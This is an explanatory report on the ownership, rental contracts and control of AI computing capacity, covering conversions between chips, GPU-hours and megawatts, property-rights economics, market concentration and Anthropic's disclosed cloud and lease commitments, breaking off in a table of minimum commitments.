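# Who controls AI computing capacity: ownership, long-term contracts, rights of use and the price of switching provider

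## How AI computing capacity is built, sold and counted

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models and to run them for customers. The chips work in data centres, large buildings with a heavy electricity supply, cooling equipment and fast networks. The biggest hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Two of the best-known AI developers own very little of this equipment. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, predominantly rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the world's stock of AI chips.)

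Outsiders learned a good deal about these rental contracts in 2026 because two companies that had signed them listed on the stock market. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought the AI developer xAI and its data centres, and it disclosed large rental agreements before selling shares. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Its shares were trading by 19 November, when the industry analyst Nick Patience said the listing put its compute contracts in front of public investors.

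### From the site to the model

The chips that run Claude first need a site with electricity. Utilities, power companies or data-centre builders usually own the generating plant and the grid connection, which last for decades, so the contracts are long too. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes power and data-centre arrangements with initial terms of 20 years and prices that rise annually. Some planned sites will burn natural gas to make their own electricity, with Anthropic bearing the fuel cost. A company that builds a gas plant for a single customer needs that customer to commit to paying for many years.

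The building also lasts for decades. Its owner is often a data-centre landlord, which supplies space, power and cooling while the tenant handles the computing. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the landlord TeraWulf has leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for twenty years, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. Landlords quote capacity in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a building can hold far more than floor area does.

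Nvidia sells the most common kind of AI chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. The cloud company that rents the chips out normally owns them, though sometimes the owner is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold particular assets and borrow against them. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, run for five years, a fair working figure for the commercial life of a chip. The hardware may function for longer, but newer models outperform it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 can perform 2.53 times as many operations per second as the older H100 but draws only about 1.4 times the power, including supporting equipment. Where electricity is scarce, replacing old chips with new ones therefore provides more computing capacity from the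 same power supply.

A building with a 20-year lease may therefore hold four sets of chips over that time. Anthropic plans for this with a stated strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when construction finishes.

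A cloud provider turns a data centre's chips into a service by connecting the machines, keeping them running and giving customers remote access. The *Cloud services market study* (2023) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, defines cloud computing as remote, on-demand access to computing resources over a network. The most basic product is "infrastructure as a service", which provides processing, storage and networking with little software on top. An AI developer can use it to train and run its own models. The developer comes last in the supply chain, deciding which models to train on the capacity it has and selling the use of them to others.

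Hyperscalers and neoclouds dominate the cloud layer. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies. The American ones are usually listed as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Ofcom used the term only for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are younger, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity.

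One company can play several of these roles. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Meta owns a very large fleet but has also signed contracts to rent capacity from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX develops its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### Ways to buy capacity

A buyer can enter this chain at almost any point. The table runs roughly from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

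| Way to buy | What the buyer promises | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | To pay the going rate for each hour it uses | Machines whenever the provider has some free |
| Interruptible | To pay for the hours it uses, and to give the machines back at short notice | Spare machines at a lower price |
| Reserved | To pay for a stated number of machines over a stated period | Assured access to them, usually at a discount |
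| Committed spend | To spend a minimum sum with one provider | A lower price, often across many of that provider's services |
| Dedicated cluster | To pay a regular fee for a particular block of chips, usually for years | Sole use of that block, which the supplier runs |
| Leased chips | To pay rent on the hardware for most of its useful life | Possession of the chips, without a place to run them unless it arranges one |
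| Leased building | To pay rent on space and power, often for decades | A powered, cooled building, without chips |

Small customers mostly use the arrangements in the first three rows. Large AI developers use the rest and commit far larger sums. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion of spending, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it.

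Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for dedicated capacity across two data-centre clusters. It also agreed to a deal for dedicated capacity with the neocloud Nscale, which plans a campus in West Virginia. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* that the Nscale deal lasts six years. Patience noted that nearly all of that deal depends on financing that nobody had arranged by mid-November.

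Leasing chips puts the developer closer to the position of an owner. In one arrangement that Cape Fear Advisors describe, a special-purpose vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic has since set up a leasing programme called Anthropic Direct. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Leasing is attractive partly because it makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three compete with Anthropic, which warns investors that they could put their own computing needs first.

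The order of the table holds only for the usual case. For example, the SpaceX contract is for a dedicated cluster, but either side can end it on ninety days' notice. One buyer may also use several of the table's arrangements at once. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic buys short-term compute, which costs more, when demand exceeds its long-term supply, and spent $5.0 billion on it in a single quarter. Even a hyperscaler can run short of capacity. Google rents chips from SpaceX as what a spokesperson called "bridge capacity", according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

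### Chips, hours and megawatts

Sellers describe capacity in whatever unit suits the deal, so two contracts are hard to compare until somebody converts them. Counting chips is the obvious method and a poor one, because chips differ so much. Epoch AI's answer is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any fleet as a number of Nvidia H100s:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)*

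The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times that, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at about two thirds of the H100's figure. These ratings don't account for memory, networking or how well a developer's software suits the chip, so two fleets with equal ratings can do quite different amounts of useful work.

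A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. A month averages 730 hours, so a thousand GPUs supply 730,000 GPU-hours a month. Rental prices are usually per GPU-hour, but they mean little unless the buyer knows which GPU is being rented, because an hour on a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalent hours.

Power is the third unit and causes the most confusion, because a figure in megawatts can refer to three different things. Chip power is the rated draw of the chips alone. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as servers and networking. Whole-site power also includes cooling and electrical losses. For an H100, Epoch AI multiplies 1,275 watts of server power per GPU by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment, which gives about 1,450 watts of IT power. Whole-site power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power, depending on the site. As a rule of thumb, a data centre draws about twice the rated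 power of its chips.

Companies seldom say whether their power figures cover only IT equipment or the whole site. OpenAI, for example, disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of compute for the end of 2025 without specifying which it meant. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power and estimates the capacity at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. According to the market-research firm IDC (2026), Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, has more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, which is close to the IT power of an H100 and too little to also cover its share of the site's other power use, so the 300 megawatts are probably IT power. Anthropic (2026) gave no number of chips when it announced a deal with Google and Broadcom in April for "multiple gigawatts" of a coming generation of TPUs,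 so the same check is not possible there.

Google's contract with SpaceX is a good worked example because its price and number of chips are public. The Next Web reported that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs with their processors, memory and related components. The contract terms quoted from the filing in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* do not name the GPU model. The conversion below assumes GB200s and uses a whole-site multiplier of 1.4, which the forecasting company FutureSearch uses for a similar estimate.

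| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total price over the full term | 33 months × $920 million | $30.4 billion |
| GPU-hours per month | 110,000 × 730 | 80 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $920 million ÷ 80 million | $11.50 |
| H100-equivalents | 110,000 × 2.53 | 280,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $11.50 ÷ 2.53 | $4.50 |
| IT power | 110,000 × 2.09 kilowatts | 230 megawatts |
| Whole-site power | 230 megawatts × 1.4 | 320 megawatts |
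| Price per megawatt of IT power per year | $11 billion ÷ 230 | $48 million |

The choice of chip matters more than anything else in the table. If SpaceX supplied H100s, the contract would cover only 110,000 H100-equivalents, at $11.50 an hour each. One-year H100 rentals had fallen to the low $2s an hour during 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the contract is much more likely to cover newer chips. The site multiplier matters less. Across Epoch AI's range, whole-site power would be between 250 and 390 megawatts.

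A price per GPU can mislead even when the seller is the same. FutureSearch estimated SpaceX's monthly rate per GPU at about $3,800 for Anthropic and about $8,400 for Google. Different chip generations could explain much of that gap, but a count of GPUs doesn't show which generation each customer is renting.

Dollar figures are also an unreliable measure of size. In October, Forlini put Anthropic's commitments to future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. In November, Patience put them at roughly $895 billion, based on the amended filing. Global Data Center Hub had already warned that the prospectus contains several overlapping measures that cover different layers of the chain and cannot simply be added together.

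These units also don't show who controls the capacity. That depends on four things: who owns the chips, and so decides whatever the contract leaves open; how firmly and for how long the contract binds each side; what the buyer may do with the capacity, including whether it may let anyone else use it; and what the buyer would lose by switching to another provider. In this example, SpaceX owns the GPUs that Google rents. The second and third factors depend on the wording of the contract, and the fourth depends largely on what Google has built on the GPUs.

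## Owning the chips and deciding how they are used

A company can hold four positions in relation to a chip: having legal title to it, operating it, having the right to use it, and being exposed to its future value. Google holds all four for the chips its own laboratory uses. At large rental sites, several companies usually share them, as at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, which supplies OpenAI under the name Stargate.

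| Position | What it means for the holder | Who holds it at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | It can sell the chips, pledge them to lenders and take them back when a lease ends | Oracle |
| Physical operation | It houses, connects and repairs the chips, and can switch them off | Oracle, in buildings that the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least in part |
| Right to use | It can run its own work on the chips, within the limits of the contract | OpenAI |
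| Exposure to later value | It gains or loses when the chips turn out to be worth more or less than expected | OpenAI during the contract, if the price is fixed; Oracle afterwards |

According to Epoch AI, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment at Abilene, and OpenAI has no known stake in the site.

Exposure to later value is the least obvious of the four because it can pass from one party to another. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $3 an hour for a chip for three years, and after one year the market price drops to $2. For the next two years, the developer pays $1 an hour more than a new customer would. When the contract ends, the exposure passes to the owner, which has to find a customer at the lower price.

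### Why title matters when somebody else has the use

Economists have a theory of why ownership matters even when a contract gives someone else the use of an asset. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set it out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore extended it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). The theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A five-year compute contract can fix the number of chips, the price and the hours of service, but it can hardly specify what happens when a training method not yet invented needs a different network layout. For Grossman and Hart, the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. They call this power the residual right of control, and they define ownership as having it.

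This power affects what both sides do long before they have to bargain. Each side spends money on the relationship, and much of that spending is worth less with any other partner. Later they bargain over whatever the contract left open, and the side that needs the other's consent has to give up part of the gain, which is called hold-up. A company that expects hold-up invests less. In the theory, the bargaining always ends in agreement, so no cluster stands idle, and the loss comes from the investments that companies don't make.

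Hart and Moore describe ownership as the ability to exclude others from an asset. A company can't own an engineer's skills, but if it owns the machines she needs, it has power over her. They conclude that assets that are worthless without each other should have a single owner, and that a person whose skills are indispensable to an asset should own it.

In a simple example, a data-centre company runs a cluster that an AI developer rents. The developer can spend $60 million rewriting its training software to suit the cluster. The new software would produce $100 million of extra value, but only if somebody rearranges the network, which costs next to nothing. The contract has no terms on network layout.

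If the data-centre company owns the cluster, it can refuse to rearrange the network after the developer has spent $60 million changing its software. The $100 million gain then depends on the owner's consent. If they split the gain equally, the developer receives $50 million and is $10 million worse off than if it had left its software alone. A developer that expects this won't start, so the two companies together forgo a net gain of $40 million. If the developer owns the cluster, it rearranges the network itself and ends up $40 million ahead.

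The data-centre company can invest too. Suppose it can spend $30 million training engineers to run these chips faster, and the extra speed is worth $50 million to whoever uses them. If the company owns the chips, it can sell the faster service to any customer and keep the $50 million. If the developer owns them, the engineers need the developer's permission to work on them, and an equal split of the $50 million gives the data-centre company only $25 million.

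| Who owns the cluster | Does the developer rewrite its software? | Does the data-centre company train its engineers? | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre company | No, it would get $50 million for $60 million | Yes, it gets $50 million for $30 million | $20 million |
| AI developer | Yes, it gets $100 million for $60 million | No, it would get $25 million for $30 million | $40 million |

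With these numbers, the developer should own the cluster. If training the engineers cost $60 million and produced $110 million, the data-centre company should own it instead, because its ownership would yield $50 million and the developer's would yield $40 million. Ownership should go to the side whose investment adds more, whether or not that side uses the chips.

The example also assumes that the rewritten software is worthless anywhere else. If part of its value would survive a move to another provider, the developer bargains from a better position, and it invests when

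*value elsewhere + ½ × (value here − value elsewhere) > cost*

If an investment costs $60 million and is worth $100 million, the developer goes ahead if more than $20 million of that value would survive a switch to another provider. A developer that rents chips may therefore invest as readily as one that owns them if it has a tolerable alternative provider.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

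The five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held roughly a quarter. Use of the chips is distributed differently from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. The table compares these estimates with ownership figures, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

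| Company | Owned | Used for its frontier AI | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.58 (Google DeepMind) | 1.01–2.55 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate | |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate | |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.00 (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 0.61–1.64 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | No estimate | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | No estimate | |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.62 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 0.55–0.70 |
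| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rank first and third among the users but own very little computing capacity. Microsoft and Amazon, second and third among the owners, are missing from the list of users because Epoch AI hasn't estimated how much compute their own AI teams have. SpaceX used slightly more compute than it owned, probably because it also rented chips from Oracle.

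Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by estimating how many each manufacturer sold, mainly from revenue and prices, and dividing them among the buyers. It assigns all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's fast-growing capital budget would have shrunk, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. It assigns 21% to Microsoft. Big buyers also pay 5% to 10% less per server, so Epoch AI increases their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

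The estimates of use rely on whatever evidence is available for each developer. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, but Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet the memo implies that it had nearly 75% of OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

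For Google DeepMind the calculation is a multiplication:

*4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 allocated to DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million*

The 0.69 allows for chips that Google has bought but not yet installed. The 0.46 is DeepMind's estimated share of Google's machine-learning compute. Google's finance chief said that about half of this compute serves the cloud business, which includes businesses' use of Google's own Gemini models. The estimate combines that statement with two educated guesses, that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. The plausible range for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in the final figure.

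Epoch AI produces the ranges by drawing each uncertain input at random many times, recalculating, and reporting the median and the middle 90% of the results. OpenAI's entire range lies inside DeepMind's, so OpenAI's narrow lead is very uncertain. Google's position as the largest owner is much more certain, since the range for its fleet starts at 4.25 million, well above Microsoft's 3.5 million. A ranking can still be reliable when ranges overlap because, as Epoch AI points out, an error in the figure for Nvidia's total sales would push several owners' figures up or down together without changing their order.

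The two datasets also cover different sets of chips, because the ownership figures include those in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the total in operation. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media or serving smaller AI companies.

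### How concentrated is ownership?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the owners' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. With a world total of 20 million, the shares of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle give

*25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,245*

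Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX brings the total to about 1,270. The remaining 21.5% belongs to owners without individual estimates. They add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and about 90 if each is as big as CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the sixth-largest owner. The index is therefore between 1,270 and 1,360. Uncertainty about the size of Google's fleet matters more. Across its 90% range, with everything else held fixed, the lower figure varies between about 1,100 and 1,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Ownership of AI compute is concentrated, but less so than five companies' 71% share suggests.

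The same sum for the five developers in the table, using their shares of the chips in operation, is about 325. The index for all users must be higher because it also includes the users responsible for the other 62% of use, including Google's and Meta's other divisions.

An index of ownership counts a chip leased out for five years the same as one its owner could reassign tomorrow. It also treats all chips as a single market, although developers can't rent most of them. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its ownership data. Only about half of Google's compute serves its cloud business. That half, some 2.5 million H100-equivalents, is smaller than Microsoft's whole fleet, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of that fleet is for rent. Chinese buyers are in a separate market because of US export controls. They own just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips, which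 Epoch AI estimates separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The index also leaves out the companies that finance the chips or guarantee the debt, which can acquire rights over the chips too.

### Cases that strain the definitions

AI XPV Platform, the vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic, separates the four positions about as far as possible. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it works. The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, and Anthropic's rent repays them over five years. Broadcom supports the $30 billion of senior debt but not the $4.5 billion of junior debt, which the vehicle repays only after the senior debt.

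If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The senior lenders are paid first from a sale, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to its $29 billion limit. If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the senior lenders the remaining $15 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion.

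According to 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, put in $0.8 billion of equity and is in effect the vehicle's owner. Title to about $35 billion of equipment belongs to a company whose shareholder supplied about 2% of the money. Atlas would lose its stake before anyone else lost anything, but Broadcom, which has no title, could lose far more. Broadcom could also end up in charge of the chips if Anthropic, which has the use of them, defaulted. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, houses the chips, and Google supports its rent. At one site Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack fails to pay, which could put it in charge of a building where Anthropic, its competitor, keeps chips.

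Epoch AI's ownership rules don't settle who should count as the owner of Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, but it may credit a technology company with a whole data centre even if outside investors own part of it through a special-purpose vehicle. Anthropic's chips resemble both cases. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own about a gigawatt of TPUs bought in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they come to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The choice between two reasonable rules could therefore move Anthropic from almost nothing to fifth place in the table of owners, and the published error ranges don't cover this uncertainty. Under the definitions used here, the special-purpose vehicle owns the chips because it holds title to them.

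KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that a second vehicle has arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic from 2027, with Broadcom again supporting the senior lenders. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly, and Anthropic's own filing warns of potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026) in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. Although Broadcom is the seller, a lender and a guarantor, it does not appear in a table of chip owners.

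Anthropic rents far more than it buys. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The annual cost of those leases depends on how long they run. If they ran for five years, like Anthropic's chip leases, they would cost $64 billion a year, about 67 times its annual rate of capital spending. If they ran for 20 years, like some of its power contracts, they would cost about 17 times that rate each year.

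Until a lease begins, Anthropic has only a promise of future use. It doesn't own or operate the equipment and can't use it. If the rent is fixed, Anthropic may already be exposed to changes in the chips' value, since a fall in market prices before delivery would leave it committed to above-market rent. How much it could avoid paying depends on the minimum-payment terms.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own machines. According to Epoch AI, this may take up to about a quarter as much compute as the fleet OpenAI rents, or some 435,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue but has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. It also can't switch these machines to research. Microsoft therefore owns, operates and uses the machines, and OpenAI only supplies the software, so Epoch AI is right to leave this compute out of OpenAI's total.

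Anthropic's models also run on cloud companies' own services. Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it and records all the revenue, but Anthropic may be no more able than OpenAI to reassign the machines. A better test of use would be whether the developer could switch the chips from serving customers to training a new model. Applying this test to both companies would leave the estimate for OpenAI unchanged and lower Anthropic's slightly, since this compute is only about 10% of Anthropic's total.

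Google owns its whole fleet of chips, and its management decides how much compute DeepMind, which is part of Google, gets. OpenAI can enforce its contract with Oracle, but DeepMind has no such contract with Google, so it can use the chips only as long as management allows. A cloud customer with a firm contract may therefore have a more secure claim to Google's chips than DeepMind does.

### From ownership to control

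Commentators often argue that five companies own most AI compute and therefore control AI. This argument depends on five premises, and there is an objection to each.

1. *The companies in the ownership table really hold title to the chips.* Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and warns readers not to use its figures for financial analysis. Outside investors own part of SpaceX's Colossus 2, for example, and lenders may have claims on chips that a company owns outright. For 2025 this probably changes little. It will matter more as the two vehicles that serve Anthropic, with nearly $100 billion of financing between them, take delivery.

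2. *Contracts leave important decisions open.* A developer that spends billions a year can afford to negotiate a very detailed contract. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper difficulty in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to foresee what those events would be worth to them, and that under certain conditions they can design a contract around those values that works as well as a complete one. Such contracts are elaborate, and real ones seldom look like them. A simpler remedy is to write down who will decide, without trying to say what. A clause that let the developer choose the network layout would have removed the hold-up problem in the example above.

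3. *The owner makes the decisions that the contract leaves open.* SpaceX is good evidence for this. It let Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026 although its own laboratory had been using that capacity. But SpaceX also operates its data centres. AI XPV Platform exists to hold racks and debt, and it has no data centre in which to do anything else with the chips. During the lease, most everyday decisions about them must fall to Anthropic and Fluidstack. Title without operation gives much less power until the lease ends or somebody defaults.

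4. *The user can't easily go elsewhere.* Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Network World quotes, argues that the hyperscalers can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" because customers have no other choice. Owners can also depend on their customers, though. If Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, then Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 capacity that Amazon had deployed by early 2026. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size for them. Dependence of this kind has to be measured contract by contract, and a share of world compute is a poor guide to it.

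5. *The owners' separate decisions add up to control over AI.* The five hyperscalers compete with one another, and a developer that one of them turns away can ask the rest. OpenAI has used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon too. This protects a developer only if somebody has chips to spare. Epoch AI reports that rental prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May 2026 because supply was tight. In a shortage, even an owner with a modest share can drive a hard bargain. What matters then is how much uncommitted capacity the other owners have that month, and neither of Epoch AI's datasets measures it.

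## What makes a capacity commitment binding

An owner can offer new customers only the capacity that its existing customers haven't reserved. That amount depends on the wording of their contracts, which news reports mostly just call "deals". One way to distinguish these contracts is by what the buyer would owe if it decided tomorrow that it needed no more compute.

| Promise | What it means | What the buyer owes if it wants nothing | Example |
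|---|---|---|---|
| Firm minimum | The buyer will pay at least a stated sum | The whole minimum, if the supplier performs | Anthropic's $110.0 billion with Amazon |
| Ceiling ("up to") | The buyer could spend this much at most | Anything from nothing to the full sum, depending on the other terms | Anthropic's "up to" $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which either side can end early |
| Option | The buyer may take more capacity on agreed terms | Nothing beyond the price of the option | A right to add 100 megawatts next year at today's price |
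| Conditional commitment | The buyer will pay if some event happens first | Nothing unless the event happens | Anthropic's contract with Nscale, which still has to find financing |
| Letter of intent | The parties plan to negotiate a contract | Usually nothing | The letter that Nvidia and OpenAI signed in September 2025, for at least 10 gigawatts |
| Announcement | A company has told the public about an agreement | Impossible to tell | CoreWeave's press release about Anthropic |

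An announcement has no legal meaning of its own. CoreWeave issued a press release about a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors didn't find the deal in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The contract may be firm, but the press release doesn't show whether it is.

One contract can also contain several of these promises. If a developer must spend $5 billion, may spend up to $8 billion and can extend the contract for two years, a headline could truthfully put the deal at $5 billion, $8 billion or a larger figure that includes the extension.

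### The take-or-pay rule

A firm minimum usually takes the form of a take-or-pay clause. The buyer pays for what it uses or pays the minimum, whichever is larger:

*payment = max(price × use, minimum)*

Suppose a developer contracts for 100 million GPU-hours a year at $3 each, with a minimum payment of $240 million. The minimum covers 80 million hours, and the supplier will sell extra hours at the same price.

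| Use | Price × use | Payment | Average price per hour | Price of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | $300 million | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 70% | $210 million | $240 million | $3.43 | $0 |
| 40% | $120 million | $240 million | $6.00 | $0 |

At 40% use, the developer pays twice the contract price for each hour it uses. But an extra hour adds nothing to its bill, which stays at $240 million until it has used 80 million hours. Until then, it should run any job that has some value.

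The clause also protects the supplier from competitors. If a rival offers hours at $2, a developer that needs 100 million hours can move 20 million of them and save $20 million. Moving any more would add $2 an hour to its costs without reducing its bill from the original supplier, so the developer would lose money on those extra hours even if the rival charged ten cents.

How tightly a minimum binds the developer depends heavily on the period over which it is measured. If the developer uses 60 million hours in the first year and 100 million in the second, an annual minimum makes it pay $240 million and then $300 million. A single two-year minimum of $480 million would save it $60 million, because its total use is worth exactly that much. Gas contracts often let a buyer take later the gas it has already paid for. This is easier with gas because it can stay in the ground until it is needed,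 whereas an unused GPU-hour can't be stored. A compute supplier that gives credit for unused hours therefore gives up capacity it could have sold later.

### When should a buyer be able to leave?

The obvious reason for a minimum purchase is to recover the large sum the supplier spent in advance. Scott Masten and Keith Crocker offered a different explanation in *Efficient Adaptation in Long-Term Contracts* (1985), a study of natural gas. They argued that a well-chosen minimum leads the buyer to leave only when somebody else has a better use for the gas.

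The same argument applies to compute. Suppose the developer agreed to pay $3 an hour and the next customer would pay $2.50. If the developer can leave for free, it will do so once an hour is worth less than $3 to it. It might then give up hours it values at $2.80 to a customer who values them at only $2.50. If it has to pay the full $3 regardless, it will keep hours that are worth only ten cents to it. An exit payment of 50 cents an hour, which is what the supplier loses, avoids both mistakes because the developer then leaves only when an hour is worth less than $2.50 to it.

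*efficient exit payment = contract price − price the next customer would pay*

The payment in this example is 17% of the contract price. For a buyer that leaves altogether, an 80% minimum would be right only if the next customer would pay no more than 60 cents an hour, and a 100% minimum only if the hours were worthless to everybody else. The size of the minimum matters less if the developer may resell the hours itself.

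Masten and Crocker therefore expected lower minimums where a gas producer had other outlets, and contracts between producers and pipelines broadly fitted the theory. They also concluded that federal price ceilings had pushed minimums too high, because pipelines that couldn't offer producers a better price competed by promising to take more gas.

The large contracts have much stricter minimums than the theory of efficient exit might seem to predict, given that compute has no price ceiling and chips were easy to re-let in the shortage of 2026. One explanation is that the minimums depend on the price the supplier could get when the buyer wants to leave. An AI developer is most likely to want to leave during a slump in demand for AI, when other developers do too. Specialised chips have fewer possible users in any market, and Anthropic already uses more than half of Amazon's deployed Trainium2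 capacity. Lenders also prefer revenue to be certain, which the theory leaves out.

### Anthropic's firm minimums

Anthropic's minimum commitments grew while it was preparing to sell shares. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, gives the September figures in the table. The newer figures for Google and Microsoft come from the amendment of 10 November, as reported in 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026) and, for the lower end of Microsoft's range, in ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026).

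| Supplier | Minimum in September | Minimum in November | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.6 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $47.2–49.2 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |

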